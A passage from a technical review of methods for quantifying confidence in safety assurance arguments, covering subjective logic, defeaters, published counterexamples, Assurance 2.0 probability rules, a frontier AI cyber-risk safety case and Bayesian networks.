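Whether to apply doubt before or after combining the premises depends on what the doubt concerns. If each of two valves might have its own leak, the doubt belongs to the separate premises. If an old pipe might bypass both valves, the doubt belongs after the combination. Herd and colleagues criticise Yuan's two templates for assuming that the strategy itself adds no uncertainty, which would leave out doubt about the pipe.

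For conjunctions, Yuan and colleagues apply deduction both before and after combining the premises. With the same two premises, belief in the conclusion is 0.41, compared with 0.46 under Herd's single deduction. The lower figure is appropriate if the two separate warrants and the overall warrant raise different doubts. If an expert has the same doubt about all three warrants, the calculation counts it three times.

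Idmessaoud and colleagues, who use Dempster-Shafer theory, include both kinds of warrant in every step that has several premises. This lets them represent the leaks and the pipe together, but the expert has to supply more numbers. Herd and colleagues' method needs fewer judgements per step, and the total saved grows with the size of the tree.

### Adding defeaters to the calculation

Duan's method counts all doubts together, although they can apply to different parts of an argument. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, such as a recorded overdose from the X-ray machine. An undermining defeater attacks a premise, for instance by showing the test equipment was faulty. An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false even if the premises are true, such as a cause of overradiation that the tests could not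 reveal. They also warn that no list of defeaters is complete.

Diemert's *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) lists the inability to account for defeaters as a limitation of quantitative methods. One response is to treat a defeater as a claim with its own degree of confidence. *Certus* (2025) describes a language for calculating confidence from fuzzy sets, in which defeaters are negative premises that reduce confidence in their parent. Users can write their own formulas, so the software checks each formula against twelve rules for handling defeaters before it calculates anything.

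Herd, Kelly and colleagues, including Diemert, formalise defeaters in subjective logic and carry their effects up the tree in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (2025). They define two operators, the sceptical challenger and the refuting challenger. The refuting challenger turns belief in the target into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The stronger the belief in the defeater, the more belief it turns into disbelief. The sceptical challenger presumably turns belief into uncertainty instead.

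Suppose the opinion on a test is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and belief in the defeater is 0.5. If the refuting challenger moves that share of the test's belief to disbelief, the opinion becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Moving the same share to uncertainty would give (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). With the conditional opinions from Herd's example, the goal above the test gets (0.38, 0.50, 0.12) in the first case and about (0.38, 0.10, 0.52) in the second. Belief in the goal is the same, but a reader would conclude only from the first result that the goal may well be false. If the defeater shows merely that the test equipment was faulty, that conclusion is unjustified, and the project needs a new test more than a new design.

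*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies the refuting challenger to a system in operation. Its example, run in a simulator, is a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. A monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the component misses at least half the nearby cones. The method fuses the resulting opinion with the opinion on the component's performance, then uses belief in a violation as a refuting challenger.

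Fusion alone can raise belief in a claim despite a violation. If the claim starts at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and one of ten frames is a violation, the nine good frames outweigh the bad one and belief rises to 0.83. The challenger then moves about 0.07 of that belief to disbelief, leaving (0.76, 0.17, 0.07). Belief is now lower than it started, as Herd and Heinemann intend. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary Bayesian updating but accept the departure to get a prompt warning.

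The size of the penalty is harder to justify. In tests before the simulation, the component found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956 before Herd and Heinemann add further uncertainty about the data. One violation in ten frames would reduce that belief to about 0.88, the same drop as if 195 of those detections had been misses. The more evidence the claim has, the more missed cones a single violation counts as. This may suit an alarm, but an assessor who wants to know what the evidence supports should also keep the original counts.

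The method also assumes that groups of ten frames are independent of one another. Frames recorded a second apart often show the same scene, so the method could apply several penalties for a single cause, such as a few cones hidden behind one another. Herd and Heinemann leave this correlation for future work.

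## Counterexamples, practical evidence and single-probability alternatives

Most of the published support for methods like Duan's and Herd's comes from worked examples in which a method produces a believable confidence figure for a small argument. Graydon and Holloway object that one believable figure cannot show that a method is reliable. They looked instead for absurd figures, arguing that even one is a good reason to doubt a method.

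### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. They tried to reproduce each published example, then changed it a little and recalculated. Wherever possible they kept the original structure, weights and combination rules, so that nobody could easily dismiss an absurd result as a misuse of the technique.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. The lack of counterexamples for the other three is not evidence in their favour, because two had no worked example to reproduce, and the researchers did not understand the claims in the third well enough to invent a plausible variant.

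In six of the nine techniques, strong evidence in one place can hide missing or adverse evidence elsewhere. The other three fail differently. One bases confidence in a hazard list on four questions about how the team compiled it. It can give very high confidence in a list written by one completely incompetent engineer and checked by another, provided that they worked independently and somebody kept the records. In another, a Bayesian network, confidence that the hazard list is complete can fall from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent while confidence in the system's safety falls only from 90 to 86 per cent.

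Hidden adverse evidence is dangerous because a project might not investigate it. Good practice after a failed test is to find out why it failed, even if the cause turns out to be harmless, but a manager could use a figure of 0.9 for the top claim as an excuse not to look.

### A failed test in the X-ray argument

The counterexample against Duan and colleagues uses an earlier version of their X-ray argument, in which each piece of evidence has an opinion instead of a count of doubts. For the software, the opinions are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for formal verification and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) for testing. For the interlock, they are (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) for the fault tree and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for testing. Duan and colleagues fuse the evidence within each branch and join the branches with "or", which gives the top claim an opinion of (0.94, 0.03, 0.02).

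Graydon and Holloway then suppose that engineers have a complete proof that the source code meets its specification, with the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05), but that a unit test in a simulator fails, with the opinion (0, 0.95, 0.05). Fusing the two opinions gives equal belief and disbelief in the software, (0.49, 0.49, 0.03), yet belief in the top claim falls only from 0.94 to 0.90.

Next they add a code inspection that finds nothing wrong, with the opinion (0.60, 0, 0.40). Belief in the software rises to 0.51, which exceeds disbelief, and belief in the top claim rises to 0.91. But the failed test might have exposed a wrongly set compiler option, which neither a proof about the source code nor an inspection of it could reveal. In that case, the inspection should not offset the failure at all.

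The table repeats the calculation with two other ways of combining the branches. The "both needed" column uses Jøsang's original conjunction rule. Some opinions do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Evidence | Either branch is enough | Counts added | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.94, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.80, 0.17, 0.03) | (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) |
| Failed test | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.62, 0.36, 0.02) | (0.40, 0.56, 0.04) |
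| Failed test plus inspection | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | (0.63, 0.35, 0.02) | (0.41, 0.55, 0.04) |

The strong interlock branch hides the software failure under "or", and partly hides it when the counts are added. It cannot hide the failure under conjunction, because belief in a conjunction never exceeds belief in its weakest premise. The failed test clearly raises disbelief in the top claim, from 0.33 to 0.56.

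However, conjunction at the top does not correct the fusion below it. At W = 2, fusion counts the proof as 38 successes, the failed test as 38 failures and the inspection as three more successes, as if all were trials of one valve. That is the wrong model for "the software operates as intended", because a single real defect refutes this claim. A better structure would require two claims, that the proof is sound and that the failed test reveals no real defect. Conjunction then gives the software (0, 0.95, 0.05), and another favourable inspection cannot raise its belief above zero.

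With that correction, "or" still gives the top claim a belief of 0.81, all of it from the interlock. This figure is reasonable if the interlock would prevent an overdose on its own. Otherwise, "or" is the wrong rule.

### One bad hazard among twenty-one

Averaging hides unfavourable evidence even more effectively. Graydon and Holloway show this with a 2013 technique by Ayoub and colleagues that averages the support for separate hazards. In their variant, a system has 21 hazards, each with a belief of about 0.8 that the designers have dealt with it, so belief in the top claim is also 0.80.

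Suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof is worthless. Belief for that hazard falls to 0.05, but the average falls only to 0.77. With 21 equally weighted hazards, no single hazard can lower the average by more than 0.048, even if belief for it falls from 1 to 0.

Graydon and Holloway recorded the worthless proof as (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), then remarked that (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) might have been more appropriate. They are right, because a bad proof does not show that the hazard is still there. The choice hardly affects the average, but it greatly changes the result of Jøsang's conjunction rule. If the other twenty hazards each have (0.995, 0, 0.005), the top claim gets about (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) with the first opinion of the proof and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) with the second.

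The conjunction rule works less well with the original figures. Twenty-one hazards with a belief of about 0.8 each combine to give a belief of 0.01, even when every proof is sound. Although the rule would not have hidden the bad hazard, anyone using it would have rejected the system before anything went wrong.

Graydon and Holloway also object that the average depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. If analysts describe the first nineteen hazards as one, leaving three, the paper reports that belief in the top claim falls from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same. The 0.079 looks like an arithmetic slip. The three beliefs are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.56. Dividing their sum by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079.

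The correct drop is still large enough to support the complaint, but it does not show that regrouping makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. Under the technique, an argument is unacceptable only when uncertainty is high compared with belief, and uncertainty here is 0.07. Conjunction is no less sensitive to regrouping, since merging claims raises its result.

### Many small doubts

The counterexamples to Cyra and Górski's technique show the opposite problem, that it can make small doubts look very large. The top claim requires that the hazard list is complete and that all twenty listed hazards are adequately mitigated. Graydon and Holloway assume that the warrants are certain and that confidence in the list is very high, and vary only the assessments of the hazards.

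When a step needs all its premises and its warrant is certain, Cyra and Górski's formulas reduce to Jøsang's original conjunction rule. The last column shows the result of applying that rule at both levels, without Cyra and Górski's unpublished scaling functions.

| Assessment of the twenty hazards | Cyra and Górski's result for the top claim | Original conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| One "with very high confidence acceptable", the rest certain | Very high confidence, acceptable | (0.64, 0, 0.36) |
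| One "with very high confidence opposable", the rest certain | No confidence | (0.21, 0.53, 0.25) |
| One "with very low confidence acceptable", the rest certain | Very low confidence, acceptable | (0.16, 0, 0.84) |
| Four certain, thirteen with very high and three with high confidence | Very low confidence, acceptable | (0.01, 0, 0.99) |

The last row shows that this objection applies directly to Jøsang's rule, and more strongly than to Cyra and Górski's. The verbal scale is partly responsible. "Very high confidence" means a belief of only 0.8, which eight successful trials would justify, and an engineer who uses those words about a hazard probably means more than that. If "very high" meant 0.99 and "high" meant 0.95, belief that all twenty hazards are mitigated would be 0.75. The assumption of independence also matters, since belief could be as high as 0.6 on the original scale if the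 doubts coincide.

Graydon and Holloway also complain that very different situations get similar results. Counter-evidence about one hazard, missing evidence about one hazard and modest doubts about many hazards all lead to little or no confidence. The three masses help here, because only the counter-evidence produces disbelief. They do not distinguish the last two cases, where nearly all the mass is uncertainty. To tell those apart, an assessor has to look one level down in the argument and see whether one hazard has almost no support or sixteen each have modest doubts. Reporting the weakest premise beside the combined opinion would make this much easier.

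### What is known from practice

Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical test. Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with students, and Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts about a method that uses belief functions to assess evidence. After a presentation, four experts strongly agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the survey shows much, because people tend to give the answer they think researchers want, and an expert who has only seen a presentation cannot know whether the method's results are accurate.

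Cyra and Górski reported applying their method to patient safety, privacy and security arguments in two EU-funded projects, and the commercial tool Nor-Sta includes it. This use shows that people can carry out the calculations, but not that the results are correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that few participants in Diemert, Shortt and Weber's 2025 study, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, or in the earlier studies it describes, showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", and some that the numbers would be trustworthy.

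Diemert still describes knowledge about the adoption of confidence methods as limited. His thesis derives requirements from the practitioner's perspective, including results that people can interpret, mechanics they can understand and effort in proportion to the benefit. Subjective logic has an advantage in interpretability if readers know what disbelief means. It does badly on understandable mechanics because few engineers could explain the correction K in deduction to a safety committee.

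The scepticism concerns quantitative methods in general, so it is weak evidence about subjective logic. Graydon and Holloway suggest three checks that could provide better evidence: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The last check would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

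Researchers would also have to explain how to use the number to make a decision. Few of the techniques include a rule for this, so a reader who sees 0.8 cannot tell whether it is too low, just enough or more than enough.

### Settling the argument before measuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are useful, but only at the end. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, asks assessors to do three things in order:

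1. Examine possible defeaters. The team must refute each one, change the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk.
2. Check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the evidence justifies the claims at the bottom and every step really follows.
3. Attach one probability to each claim, and calculate upward.

Residual doubt still requires some judgement. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

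Bloomfield and Rushby consider Jøsang's subjective logic and Dempster-Shafer theory ill-suited to their purpose, which is to measure only the strength of support. They think these methods combine judgments about objections, logic and strength of support. In their own approach, assessors calculate strength only after accepting every claim in the case as true. Substantial disbelief in a claim would have stopped the process earlier, so the finished case does not need to represent disbelief.

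They also use this order to answer Graydon and Holloway. They concede that their own rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, but reply that assessors would never have accepted the weak subclaim as true, so the calculation would not have begun. The reply is good, but it depends entirely on the earlier stages. A project that uses subjective logic could adopt the same safeguard simply by requiring someone to investigate every item of adverse evidence, whatever the top claim's opinion is.

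The final figure is supposed to help with practical choices, such as how much more assurance work a project should pay for. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

R = P·R₁ + (1 − P)·R₀

P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right and R₀ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose P is 0.95, and the yearly chance of an accident is one in a million for R₁ and one in a thousand for R₀. The overall chance is then about 51 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt about the argument, so reducing R₁ further would barely lower the total.

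### The product and the sum of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier papers offered two rules for a claim that needs several subclaims. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the subclaims' confidences assumes that the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule works without that assumption. It adds the subclaims' doubts (1 minus the confidence in each) and treats the total, capped at 1, as the greatest possible doubt about the claim. For subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the product is 0.61. The doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 add up to 0.45, so the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees a confidence of at least 0.55.

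If no subclaim has any disbelief, the product rule gives the same value as the belief calculated by Jøsang's original conjunction rule. The sum of doubts gives the lower bound on that belief when nothing is known about how the subclaims depend on each other.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls at every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim of a large case is always very low. The rules also largely ignore the argument's structure. Ten pieces of evidence give the same product whether or not they support one another sensibly, so the result cannot help anyone choose between two arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest the rules as a supplement, because a sharp fall in confidence can draw attention to a weak subclaim.

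### A cyber-misuse case for frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied these two earlier rules, not subjective logic, to part of a safety case for an advanced general-purpose AI model. The safety case's top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The argument is based on inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The two subclaims are that the model would not give useful extra help to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

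The assessed fragment had only seven components. For overall confidence to reach 95 per cent, each component needed about 99.3 per cent under both rules. The seventh root of 0.95 is 0.9927, and dividing the permitted doubt of 0.05 equally among the seven components gives each a doubt of 0.0071, or a confidence of 0.9929.

Subjective logic would not have made the target easier to reach. Under the original conjunction rule, each component would need a belief of 0.9927 with no disbelief, which with W = 2 takes 272 successful trials and no failures. It is hard to imagine what would count as 272 trials of "the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve where a component depends on uncertain future events, and harder still for a whole case. They point out that several different arguments for one claim might do better than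 a list of claims that must all hold. They also found that trying to produce the numbers can improve the safety case, even when the numbers are difficult to defend.

### Different rules for different kinds of support

Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim. The table uses confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 throughout.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
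|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they remove the same concerns by independent methods | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |
| Contained: one subclaim removes every concern that the others do | Take the highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Partitioned: each covers a different part of the concerns | Average, weighted by share of the risk (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.865 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the success of those before it | Multiply conditional confidences (here 0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |

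The newer rules represent the doubt about a claim as an area containing all the ways the claim could be false. Each subclaim removes part of the area, and the rules differ in how much these parts overlap. Confidence can therefore rise from the subclaims to the claim they support, which never happens under the older rules.

The last row of the table covers another claim examined by Barrett and colleagues, that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. The developers have a day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the safety case and a day to take the system offline. The confidences in these steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Sum of doubts gives 0, and the product gives about 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exactly right here, because each confidence already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

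This example is hard to reconcile with their reply to Graydon and Holloway. If assessors calculate only after accepting every subclaim as true, they should not have calculated with a subclaim whose confidence was 48 per cent. Either the earlier stages let through weak subclaims, which averages can then hide, or this case was not ready for the calculation.

With equal weights, the rule for partitioned concerns gives 0.85, but the probability that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 0.8, the confidence in the weakest one. The average is correct for a claim such as "the plant will cope with the next hazard that arises", if each weight is the chance that the corresponding hazard comes next. It is wrong for "the designers have dealt with every hazard", which is false if they missed even one.

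Bloomfield and Rushby could use the weights to answer the complaint about regrouping better than they do. Suppose two hazards with equal shares of the risk have confidences of 0.95 and 0.50, so the average is 0.725. If analysts split the first into ten smaller hazards, each with a confidence of 0.95, and give all eleven equal weight, the average rises to 0.91. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower. They could instead have divided the first hazard's weight among its ten parts, which keeps the average at 0.725.

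### What one probability leaves out

In Assurance 2.0, a sideclaim states the conditions under which a step is valid, much as a warrant does. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence from the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts leaves 0.5 per cent doubt, or 99.5 per cent confidence. The sideclaim is that the two methods are adequately diverse, and if confidence in it is only 90 per cent, overall confidence falls to about 90 per cent.

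That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although nobody has found anything wrong with the tests. Multiplying leaves the claim with no support if independence fails. If testing would still justify 95 per cent then, the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent.

Hafver and colleagues describe another way to handle a doubtful justification, but advise against using it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. If A is the probability from the subclaims and B is the probability that the justification holds, the claim's probability is A·B + 0.5·(1 − B). With A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, this gives 0.70, whereas multiplying A by B, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, gives 0.45. Discounting with a base rate of 0.5 also gives a projected probability of 0.70.

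The two figures measure different things. A half-trusted justification gives a claim little support, but it does not make the claim more likely false than true. So 0.45 makes sense as a belief, meaning the amount of support the argument provides, but not as the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence in roughly the first way, as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, while Bloomfield and Rushby define it as the probability that the claim is true. A reader cannot tell whether the remaining 0.55 represents evidence against the claim or work that nobody has done.

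### Cases that are unfinished or in dispute

For a finished case this loss may not matter, because the assessors have already dealt with the evidence against it. But people also have to judge cases long before they are finished. A project may reach a milestone with half its tests still to run, or a regulator may reject the dismissal of a defeater that the developer considers closed. Diemert adds that some cases are never finished, because engineers increasingly update them with live data from the system in operation and then have to ask whether they are confident in the current version.

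Disbelief is useful information in all these situations, as it was for the untested valve and the one that failed half its trials. A 48 per cent confidence in detecting cyberattacks could mean (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) after a large trial of the monitoring, or (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 0.48 if nobody has run a trial.

Bloomfield and Rushby can answer that their method already covers this, since an open objection appears in the case as a defeater that the team has to resolve before going further. A written defeater explains the problem better than any number, but it does not show how much the objection matters to the top claim. A team with fifty open defeaters needs that information to decide which to resolve first. Hafver and colleagues have the same difficulty with their labels of true, false and uncertain. They say that any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain, and accept this because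 they think nobody should approve an argument with uncertainties left in it. That rule is sensible for approval but does not help a team choose which uncertainty to remove first.

A team might therefore use opinions while it is still finding and resolving objections, then switch to a single probability once it has done so. If substantial disbelief remains at that stage, the case is incomplete.

### Bayesian networks

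None of the simple rules works when subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. If the assessor can describe the dependence, a Bayesian network can include it in the calculation. Each node stands for something uncertain, arrows show which other nodes it depends on, and a table gives its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' values.

Bloomfield and Rushby use one to examine software testing. Engineers use the same specification to write the software and to derive the test oracle, which determines whether each test result is correct. A bad specification can therefore cause both faulty software and an oracle that fails to detect the fault. A rule that treats "the software passed its tests" and "the oracle is correct" as independent does not account for this common cause.

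An assessor can use the network to reason in both directions, for example to calculate how often faulty software would pass. The paper gives 33 per cent, falling to 13 per cent if the team first checks that the specification is testable. However, the probabilities printed in the paper give about 14 and 8 per cent. Changing the chance that faulty software passes with a bad oracle from the printed 0.30 to 0.86 reproduces the published figures. The advice to check the specification still holds, but the example shows how easily even specialists can miss one wrong entry in a table.

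Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the probabilities in this example, and that the relationships between the figures matter more than the figures themselves. They recommend a network only for the steps with complex dependence. Nobody can generate one automatically from the argument tree, because the tree does not record the dependence. The probability tables also grow quickly. A true-or-false conclusion with ten true-or-false premises needs 1,024 probabilities unless the assessor can justify a simpler formula.
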